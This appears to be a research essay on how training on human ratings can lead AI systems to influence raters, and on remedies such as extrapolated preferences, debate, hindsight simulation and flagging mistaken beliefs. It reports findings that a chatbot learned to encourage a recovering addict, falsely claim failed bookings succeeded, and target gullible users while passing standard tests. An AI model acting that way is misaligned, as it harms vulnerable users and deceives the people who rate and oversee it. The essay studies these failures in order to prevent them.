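Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it would not prevent all harmful influence. Clickbait gets an immediate click and erodes the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. But Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two reward functions and one irreversible change of mind, that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it would allow higher average ratings from then on.

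Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believed them, the system would keep showing them to him and would try to persuade him again if he changed his mind. Retraining the system periodically might not help, since Bob would still be a believer when the developers asked for his preferences again.

A system that follows a person's initial preferences can also make that person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although the life won't make him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self wanted this. So a system that ignores changes in a person's preferences can still cause them.

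Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or rule out too much. The most cautious one allows the system to act only if its behaviour is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will often be the result and suggest it may be a reason to reconsider building the system.

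### Preferences before and after the influence

The two-action example assumed that the outcome really was bad. When a system changes someone's preferences, the person may judge the outcome bad only before the change. Suppose a pupil who dislikes mathematics rates a year of lessons at −1 beforehand and 3 afterwards, having come to enjoy the subject. A non-smoker rates a smoking habit at −1 beforehand and 3 once addicted, because a cigarette then brings great relief. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases.

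The system should provide neither the lessons nor the cigarettes if only the earlier preferences count, and both if only the later ones do. Requiring the earlier and later selves to agree also rules out both the lessons and the cigarettes. Most people would want the lessons and not the addiction, but no rule based only on these numbers can produce that result. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, noting that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable.

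The person's opinion of the change itself provides more information. Many smokers wish they didn't want cigarettes, but few people who have learned to enjoy mathematics wish they didn't. The rating of 3 for smoking records relief from a craving, but not the smoker's opinion of having the craving. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about changes in preference, and suggest adding them.

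Asking for consent beforehand would also help, but it has limits. Pupils rarely choose to attend school, and an adult may accept a first cigarette without understanding addiction. It is also not always clear that an earlier request should bind a later self. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow. If Alice changed her mind after months of reassurance from an assistant trained to keep her satisfied, her new request is weak evidence that the old one was wrong. The assistant has more reason to follow a preference that survives informed reflection, as long as the reflection is free of the same influence.

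### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' approval produces such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and give the feedback. In each round, they updated the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst feedback, using KTO, the method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

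They created four kinds of conversation, in which simulated users described a temptation such as drug use, asked for help with a booking, asked whether to do something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses in some way. The chatbot began giving harmful responses within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It told a chef who was recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose would help him through a stressful evening. When the booking tool failed, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check.

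These behaviours are manipulation in different senses. Encouraging the chef exploits a wish for approval he already had, as sycophancy does. The clearest manipulation occurred in conversations with users who were undecided about a harmful choice. The researchers had arranged for users who made that choice to enjoy it and give better feedback afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

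Williams and colleagues then repeated the conversations about temptation with only a small share of susceptible users. The chatbot could read a short description of each user, which suggested whether the person was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to behave harmfully towards them and normally towards everyone else. When two versions of a user called Mateo asked for help with his anger, the chatbot told the independent one to look for its causes and told the gullible one that his wife should be more submissive.

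Average measurements can easily miss behaviour aimed at so few people. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting, and the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all. When one user wondered whether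 subtitles would be tiring at a film festival, the chatbot said they could be and recommended trying a shorter film first. Such harm was hard for the filter to detect because it looks like ordinary advice.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users reward harm, and chose situations where they expected problems. The study therefore shows what training does with such feedback, but not how often real people give it. The descriptions also made susceptible users unusually easy to identify. In further tests, where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot could learn to identify them from subtler clues, but sometimes less reliably.

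The models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. A current system's safety training might help it resist this training better, or the system might be better at identifying which users to target. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. But when they trained over as many as ten exchanges, the harm did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators in their experiment but didn't test whether a system targets vulnerable individuals.

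### How persuasive current systems are

More recent evidence shows that AI systems can change real people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

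Ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points compared with the control group, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, raised their estimated effect to 9.7 points, though the increase was not statistically significant. Among participants who had initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

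In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a fundraising company raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Limiting how much a system can say in defence of its own work might therefore protect raters, though the experiments didn't test this.

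The researchers told the systems to persuade, so these results show that the systems can persuade people, but not that training on ratings would lead them to do so with their raters. Raters may also be harder to persuade about work they can inspect than about a policy they know little about. But the two-action example only requires the system to persuade raters often enough, and current systems are clearly better at persuasion than most people.

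When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect raters, because they usually rate an output soon after reading it, when its influence is strongest. The effect also has little time to fade if a rater talks to the same system every day.

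## Extrapolating to what a better-informed rater would say

Raters who are protected from manipulation can still be mistaken, for example in believing that rinsing a baby's bottle sterilises it. One proposed remedy is to train on the rating a rater would give with better information, more consistency or longer reflection. The system has to predict these extrapolated preferences, because the rater hasn't expressed them.

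Correcting a factual belief is the easiest of these steps. Most raters who learn that bacteria survive rinsing will give a lower rating to an answer that recommends only rinsing a bottle. Removing an inconsistency, such as a circular preference, is harder because there may be no fact about the answers that determines which choice the rater should give up. Predicting what the rater would think after years of reflection, or as a wiser person, is the hardest because it isn't clear that such a person's judgments would still represent the rater's.

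### Gin and petrol

In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams accepts that, given this false belief, the person would be acting rationally if they mixed the petrol with tonic and drank it. But he concludes that, although they think they have a reason to drink it, they don't, because it won't satisfy their desire for gin.

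Suppose a robot pours the drink and the person rates it 9 out of 10 before tasting it. A developer who replaces the 9 with a very low rating relies on a desire the person already has and a fact about the bottle, so the correction doesn't impose anyone else's values. The person would make the same correction after smelling the glass. This is a strong argument for correcting simple factual errors. Williams adds that the unknown fact has to bear fairly directly on the action. Otherwise we would say only that the person would have a reason to act if they knew the fact.

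Williams also allows that people's desires can change as they deliberate. Someone might decide which of two conflicting aims matters more, or imagine a move abroad in enough detail that they stop wanting it. Imagination can create new desires too. But deliberation has to start from something the person already cares about. Williams gives the example of Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that he join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thinks Owen has no reason to enlist if no sound deliberation from his own motives would lead him to do so.

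This rules out extrapolating Owen into a proud soldier just because a developer thinks a wiser Owen would value family honour. It doesn't settle what to do when deliberation could lead to different conclusions. Imagining the move abroad might end the desire on one occasion and strengthen it on another, and the person might have reasoned equally well both times. This problem doesn't arise in the petrol case, because everyone who wants gin and learns what is in the bottle reaches the same conclusion.

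### A fully informed adviser

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, calls these theories full information accounts and lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among their supporters. Actual desires are a poor guide, since someone may desperately want to marry a high-school sweetheart who would make them miserable. Sobel adds that a person who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but would love it.

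In his 1979 book, Brandt defines a thing as good if a person would desire it after what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this as a process in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that would affect their desires, drawn from logic, publicly accessible evidence and the science of the day. Nobody tells the person what to value, but any error in current science remains. The result may also depend on how the person pictures the facts, for example as lives saved or lives lost in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment. Brandt's definition would need a way to decide which description counts, or a reason to expect repetition to remove the difference.

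Railton instead idealises the person and asks what the idealised person would advise. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the definition from his 1986 article *Moral Realism*. A+ is a person, A, given unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. A's good is what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if A+ were in A's position.

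Asking what A+ would advise A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, avoids a mistake called the conditional fallacy. A+ already knows everything, so he has no use for a doctor's opinion. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, a doctor's opinion would be no good to A either. A similar mistake could occur with ratings of computer code. A perfectly informed programmer might prefer code without comments, while the actual user can't follow it without them. Asking what the informed programmer would want for the actual user gives the right answer, which is code with comments.

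But it is unclear what happens when full information could turn A into more than one kind of A+. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) imagines that A+ converts to a religion, a step the evidence permits but doesn't require. A+ now wants A to convert too, though this would be unreasonable from A's point of view. Shemmer thinks the best reading of Railton limits A+ to advice that A could reasonably accept, at least in principle, but he argues that this version no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by a good life.

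### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applies extrapolation to everyone at once, as a goal for a superintelligent AI. In his first example, which is much like the petrol case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A and his "volition" is for box B. He then imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want for one. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by then he might be someone today's Fred wouldn't recognise.

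Yudkowsky proposes working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would start from detailed models of people's minds and predict how their wishes would develop. He doesn't specify the calculation, and expects a generally intelligent AI to learn how to do it.

Extrapolating to the people we wish we were is meant to handle desires that we reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. The AI can see that Fred actually hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of his extrapolated volition. The extrapolation therefore corrects much more than factual errors, since Fred may know everything relevant about Steve.

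Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is, muddle is how much it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly and leaves options open where they diverge. If the predictions become too chaotic, it asks a programmer or shuts down safely instead of guessing. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority vote.

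Under Yudkowsky's proposal, objections need less agreement than positive instructions. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not encouraging everyone to fill their lives with them. A developer could likewise let a better-informed rater's predicted objection block an answer, without treating predicted enthusiasm as enough reason to give one. These rules are tentative. Yudkowsky writes in the same essay that part of it is already obsolete, and he reconsiders the rules about influence.

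### Deliberation under better conditions

In 2012, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed defining an AI's goal as the function a particular person would write down after deliberating under idealised conditions, in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer and a very long time to use it. The AI would act on its best estimate of the result, without needing to run the simulation.

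His 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents" uses something closer to ordinary ratings. The system estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer judges one action at a time and doesn't have to describe everything they value. The system can help the overseer think, so the overseer could become better informed as the system becomes more capable.

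If an overseer's deliberation could reach different conclusions, the expected rating averages over them. This always produces an answer, but it can hide the fact that the overseer has no settled one. Suppose the overseer has an even chance of concluding that a plan deserves 10 or 3, and would certainly give another plan 6. The system chooses the first plan because its expected rating is 6.5, although there is a 50% chance that the overseer would have rejected it on reflection. Yudkowsky's rules would be more likely to leave the choice open.

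### Building values from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong doubts that people have a complete set of values for an AI to discover. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, he suggests that people have clear preferences only within partial models, which are simplified pictures of familiar situations, and that their full reward function has to be constructed from these preferences.

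His 2019 research agenda describes how this synthesis might work. The AI would identify the comparisons people make when they imagine simple situations, give each partial preference a weight, and combine them into one function. People's preferences about their own preferences would help settle conflicts. For example, if someone's wish to rest in the evening has a weight of 4 and their wish to exercise has a weight of 3, the synthesis would favor resting. But if they also wish they were less attached to resting, and the synthesis halves the weight of resting to 2, it would favor exercise.

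The answer depends on halving the weight, a decision the person never made. Reducing it by only a tenth would leave resting ahead. Armstrong accepts that different methods of synthesis can give different results, and aims for an adequate result rather than a uniquely correct one. This is more modest than predicting what a perfectly wise person would say, and it keeps the result closer to preferences people have now. It also gives the developer who chooses the method considerable influence over what counts as the person's values.

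Armstrong uses a short conversation to illustrate the danger of assuming that people already know their values. An AI asks someone what they really want, and the person says money. The AI asks whether they are sure, and they say yes. If the AI assumes that the person knows their complete reward function, it has no reason to ask anything else and will start maximising money.

If the AI treats the answer as part of a simplified model, it will ask about cases where someone has money but lacks the things people associate with it. For example, it might ask whether the person would want a large fortune if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them. Armstrong concedes that the synthesis could still fail, but at least the AI would investigate further. His warning also applies to asking raters to confirm their choices. A second "yes" may show only that the rater is still using the same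 incomplete picture, even if they are sincere and consistent.

### Whether an informed self speaks for the actual one

Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed adviser might be too different from the person who needs the advice. Norlin (1995), reviewing *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, illustrates her argument with a person who bluntly points out their friends' faults. To understand how the friends feel, the adviser needs empathy that the person may lack. The adviser then wants the person to be kinder, but the person doesn't care how the friends feel. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them loves it.

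Railton's definition partly answers this objection, because A+ has to advise A as A actually is, so an adviser who loves chocolate can recommend vanilla. But Shemmer points out that the definition doesn't explain how A+ should adjust his own desires to suit A. A wine expert, for example, might not recommend an expensive bottle to someone who would enjoy a cheap one just as much. To make that adjustment, the expert needs some idea of what is good for the other person, which is what the definition was supposed to provide. Requiring A+ to be benevolent has the same problem, since benevolence means wanting what is good for someone.

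Rosati also argues that full information accounts can't properly address what kind of person to become, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that people's ideals are among their motives. The blunt friend may already wish to be more considerate, so an adviser who builds on that wish is not a stranger. This reply helps only if the person has such an ideal.

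David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information the adviser needs, because some knowledge comes only from experience. The adviser would have to know what every possible life is like from the inside. The forum post *Against utilitarianism* outlines two ways this might work. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them, the memories could change how later lives feel. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it may judge them differently at different times, and there is no obvious rule for combining the verdicts.

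One reply in the post is that the adviser doesn't have to be infallible. A commenter adds that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, the lives may not be comparable. Norlin argues that Rosati hasn't shown the ideal adviser to be impossible, and that a more modest account could define full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. These replies are persuasive for most ratings. Someone comparing two kitchens needs to know about the broken plates in the cupboard but doesn't need to know what it is like to live as a monk. The objection is stronger if a system has to predict which career or way of life a rater would choose with perfect understanding.

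Sobel later defended idealisation against a different challenge, from David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?*. Enoch points out that we change a watch's battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's desires make things good for them, it is unclear why we should correct the desires first. A developer who thinks that ratings define what is good faces the same question about correcting ratings.

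Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. People comparing ice creams might clean their palates between flavours, so that the last one doesn't affect how the next one tastes. This makes sense even if their favourite flavour depends only on what they like. The reply works well for factual corrections, because a rater who mistakes a fake grasp for a real one is judging something that didn't happen. It gives less support to making the rater wiser, since that could change what the rater likes as well as their idea of what they are judging.

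### When reflection leads to different places

The order in which people learn things should not affect what they end up believing if they only update factual beliefs and follow the rules of probability. Suppose a rater gives even odds that a bridge is safe. One inspection result is four times as likely if the bridge is safe as if it is unsafe, and a second, independent result is half as likely. The odds become 1 × 4 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of safety, whichever result the rater sees first.

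No comparable rule governs how people's values change. Suppose a rater is undecided about whether a chatbot should tell parents a teenager's secret. A story about a betrayed confidence would move the rater towards secrecy, and a story about a preventable injury would move them equally far towards telling. But after being moved by one story, the rater would dismiss the other, so they would end up on the side of whichever they heard first. A system that chooses the order of the stories could therefore determine the rater's conclusion, which gives it another way to manipulate the rater without saying anything false.

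A developer could predict the rater's judgement for several orders and use only the conclusions common to all of them. Yudkowsky's measure of spread has a similar purpose. But there may be few shared conclusions on the very questions where the rater needs help. Other questions may have no stable answer. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers someone who knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. More accurate prediction won't resolve this, since the person can already predict both preferences.

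Different people may also reach different conclusions after reflection. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a random pattern in a simulated grid will eventually die out. Learning more might give them new interests without giving them the same ones. Better information will resolve disagreements between raters that rest on a factual mistake, but not those between raters who want different things.

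Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, so he doesn't assume that everyone will agree. He considers giving each person their own extrapolated wish, but rejects this as a starting point because programmers would have to decide how different people's wishes interact. He worries that any mistake in those rules would become permanent. Differing wishes are less of a problem for a chatbot, which can give one user a short answer and another a long one. They are still a problem when an answer affects someone else, such as the teenager whose parents are asking about a secret.

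### How errors return

A system has to predict the rating a better-informed person would have given, because it can't observe that rating. It makes the prediction from a model of the actual rater, and building that model requires assumptions that behaviour alone can't supply. If those assumptions are wrong, the model can reproduce the rater's mistakes. For example, if it treats the rater's belief about rinsing as a fondness for rinsed bottles, it will predict that a better-informed rater would still approve of them.

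Errors can also build up over a long extrapolation. Suppose a system predicts each change in a rater's outlook correctly 95% of the time, and each prediction builds on the one before. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 20 of 20 changes right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The share of wrong final ratings could be lower than 64%, because some mistakes might cancel out or not affect the rating. But a system that optimises for the predicted rating will favour outputs for which the prediction is too high, as it does with any other reward model.

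Developers can check a short extrapolation by telling the rater the missing fact and asking for a new rating. Checking a long one is much harder. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800, when even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Their disgust would not have been evidence that the future had gone wrong. If raters reject a prediction of what they would think after centuries of moral progress, the prediction may be wrong or the raters may not have made that progress yet. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to inspect the predicted outcome before the AI acts, but doesn't decide whether the plan needs one.

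He recommends a much stricter rule for people who want to help their friends. They shouldn't extrapolate beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. He thinks an AI would need different precautions, since its abilities and motives would differ from ours. Still, this is a good rule for systems whose predictions nobody has tested. It would let a system correct the gin drinker, or resolve an inconsistency if the rater accepts the solution, but not overrule a rater because they might come to think differently.

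### Ratings after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* turns the easiest step into a training method called hindsight simulation. A chatbot advises a customer choosing between three products. The customer decides, and a separate model simulates the outcome, such as whether the chosen television has the 8K resolution the customer required. The rater evaluates the chatbot only after seeing this outcome. Developers can hide the conversation from the simulating model so that an over-optimistic sales pitch won't make the outcome look better.

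During training, a language model played the customers and raters, supplying 10,000 comparisons for each task. In the study with 200 shoppers, the researchers measured both satisfaction and how well the purchases met the shoppers' requirements. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. Someone who paid £800 when the cheapest suitable product cost £600 would score 0.75.

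| Training | Average purchase score | Rate of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.43 | 23% |

In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it. Hindsight training on shopping also improved results on separate tests of truthfulness. On one set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.44 for the original model.

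*RLHS* argues that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation's errors. This removes the incentive to create false expectations, but not to exploit errors that already exist. If the simulation wrongly predicts that one brand of laptop lasts for ten years, the chatbot will earn good ratings by recommending that brand. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with complicated, long-term consequences.

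The method also takes the customer's values as given. The study gave participants their requirements, so nobody had to work out whether they needed 8K resolution. If a customer later wishes they had spent the money on a holiday, their priorities have changed, and simulating the television would not predict that.

### Critics and debaters

AI systems can also help raters notice mistakes before they give a rating. In a 2022 OpenAI study by Saunders and colleagues, people who saw critiques written by a language model found about 50% more flaws in summaries. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise computer code. Raters preferred its critiques of naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code to human ones 63% of the time. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

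Like hindsight, these critiques mostly correct factual beliefs. For example, a rater who thinks a program works learns that it fails on an empty list. A critic could also help with inconsistency by pointing out that the rater penalised the same flaw in an earlier answer, though neither study tested this. In both studies the critic could be wrong, so the rater still had to judge whether each critique was correct.

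Debate gives the rater two opposing advisers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people judged answers to questions about long stories they hadn't read. They chose correctly 84% of the time after two human experts debated the answer, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

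In both experiments, debaters could support their claims with quotes from the story that judges knew were genuine. Part of the benefit therefore came from judges seeing some of the text. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate beat advice from a single model, but it consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

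Debate also comes closer than hindsight to helping people reflect, since debaters can argue about what matters as well as what happened. But all the questions in these experiments had known answers, and questions about which values are wiser do not. An 88% success rate on questions about stories is therefore little evidence of whether debate would lead people to wiser values. Debaters who are better at persuasion than at reasoning might also lead judges away from conclusions they would have reached on their own. An opponent reduces this risk if it can expose misleading arguments in terms the judge understands.

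### Predicting a considered judgement

To use extrapolated ratings on a large scale, a model would have to predict people's considered judgements without taking each person through the process of forming them. *RLHS* tests this indirectly for simple facts. Its simulated raters predicted how customers would feel after learning the outcome, and training on those predictions produced a chatbot that real people rated more highly in hindsight. That result would have been unlikely if the simulated ratings had been very different from real ones. But the test didn't measure how accurately the model predicted any one person's rating.

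In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed more than 1,000 people for about two hours each, then had a language model use the interviews to predict each person's answers to survey questions. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would match about 68%. These were predictions of ordinary survey answers, not of what people would say after learning more or thinking for longer. A model could predict the answers well by reproducing people's misunderstandings.

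A direct test would record people's first judgements and have the model predict their later ones. The participants would then learn the relevant facts, hear arguments on both sides and judge again. If 80% of them kept their first judgement, a model that always predicted no change would be 80% accurate, so the most informative cases would be those where people changed their minds. The test would also need several groups who received the facts and arguments in different orders. If the groups reached different conclusions, the developer would have to decide which to use as the reward, even if the model had predicted them all correctly.

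## Flagging ratings that rest on a false belief

In belief-mismatch flagging, a system leaves the rater's answer unchanged but reports that it seems to depend on a false belief. The rater can then look at the evidence and decide whether to change the answer. This is a more modest approach than extrapolation, which replaces the answer with a prediction. No published work seems to set out the whole procedure or test it in RLHF, but a developer could assemble it from research on robots that explain their plans, displays that correct people's beliefs, and ways of getting a system to report the information it has.

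### The procedure

1. Predict the rating from a model of the rater's values and beliefs. If the prediction is far from the actual rating, the model isn't good enough for the later steps.
2. Estimate the belief behind the rating, from the rater's other answers or by asking.
3. Compare that belief with the system's own world model.
4. Put the system's estimate in place of the rater's belief, keep the rater's values the same, and predict the rating again.
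5. If the rating changes by more than a set amount, show the rater the evidence and ask again. If nobody can ask the rater again, withhold the rating from training.

Suppose a rater gives a bridge design 8 out of 10, believing that the bridge has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The system estimates 1 in 100. The rater's scores for other designs suggest that each percentage point of risk lowers a score by 5. The system's estimate is 0.99 percentage points higher than the rater's, so the predicted rating after correction is

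8 − 5 × (1 − 0.01) = 3.05

The table shows what would happen with other estimates if the system flags changes of more than 1 point.

| System's estimate of the risk | Predicted rating after correction | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.00 | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7.95 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.55 | No |
| 1 in 100 | 3.05 | Yes |

In the second row, the rater is wrong by a factor of two, but correcting the mistake would barely change the score. Correcting a false belief about where the steel was made might not change it at all. Flagging these mistakes would take up the rater's time without improving the reward.

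Whether a mistake matters also depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the rater underestimates the risk of two designs by the same 0.99 percentage points and scores them 8 and 6. The corrected scores are 3.05 and 1.05, which are still 2 apart, so a developer who only wants to know which design is better doesn't need a flag. But if the scores were 8 and 7.9, underestimating only the first design's risk by 0.03 percentage points would put the designs in the wrong order.

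The system also has to correct all the relevant beliefs together. Suppose the rater also thinks the bridge will last 30 years when it will last 100, and learning this would add 5 points to the rating. Correcting both beliefs gives 8.05, so the original score was about right, but only because the two errors roughly cancel out. Correcting only the belief about risk would make the rating less accurate.

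After flagging a rating, the system should ask the rater for a new risk estimate as well as a new score, because the score alone would not show whether the rater's beliefs or values explain it. If the rater accepts the estimate of 1 in 100 and gives the bridge a 7, they mind the risk less than the system predicted. If they repeat the 8 and still believe the risk is 1 in 10,000, they are disputing the evidence.

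Withholding ratings can amount to overruling the raters. Suppose 60 of 100 raters approve of a design, and the system withholds 30 of those approvals because they seem to rest on a false belief. Only 30 of the remaining 70 ratings (43%) are approvals, so the majority now rejects the design. If the system was wrong about the belief, its mistake will carry over into training. Asking the raters again is therefore better where possible, and people should review a sample of the withheld ratings.

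### Model reconciliation

Researchers who study how robots explain their plans have worked on a similar problem. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot tuck in its arm and thinks it is wasting time.

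In model reconciliation, the robot looks for corrections to the person's model that would make its plan look best. An explanation is complete if

cost(robot's plan, corrected model) = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

Here the person only needs to be told that the robot can't move until it has tucked in its arm. But if the person later learns that the robot also has to crouch, and doesn't know that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. The bridge example has the same problem, since one correction can mislead a rater who holds other false beliefs.

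The researchers tested their method on simulated people, creating each person's model by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In block-stacking and rover problems, the two models differed in about 10 ways, but one to three corrections were enough. In delivery problems with five differences, the robot needed four or five corrections. The search also took much longer when the models differed more. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

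These results suggest that short flags can sometimes correct a rating even when the rater is wrong about many things. But the researchers gave the robot the person's exact model, while a developer would have to estimate the rater's beliefs.

### Choosing what the rater sees

A system can also correct a belief by changing what the person observes. *Assisted Perception*, a 2020 paper by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, describes an assistant that estimates the true state of the world and predicts what a person would believe after seeing various displays. It then shows the display that should bring the person's belief closest to its own estimate. For example, if a driver's video feed arrives late, the assistant could show where the car probably is now. The researchers tested the method with 12 people on four tasks, including a driving game with this kind of delay, and reported that it improved their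 performance.

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) applies a similar idea to a robot's movements. The robot acts to make people's beliefs about it as accurate as possible, so that they can make better decisions.

For the bridge, the system could show a table of stresses, a simulation of the failure, or a statement that one in every 100 such bridges would collapse. It should choose whichever gives the rater the most accurate idea of the risk. However, the most effective display may be literally false. If someone overestimates distances, showing obstacles closer than they are could give them a correct belief. That might help a driver, but a rater who has to judge the system's evidence needs a true picture. The system also tries to bring the rater's belief close to its own estimate, so if that estimate is wrong, the display will pass on the error.

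### Getting the system to report what it knows

Flagging works only if the system reports its own estimate accurately. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train a system to do this. They imagine a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief could take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. The system may have detected the theft, but people watching the video can't tell that the diamond is gone.

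Developers could train a "reporter" to read the system's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the system has worked out, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both kinds of reporter give the right answers in training, because people are right in those cases, but after the theft only the first kind reports that the diamond is gone.

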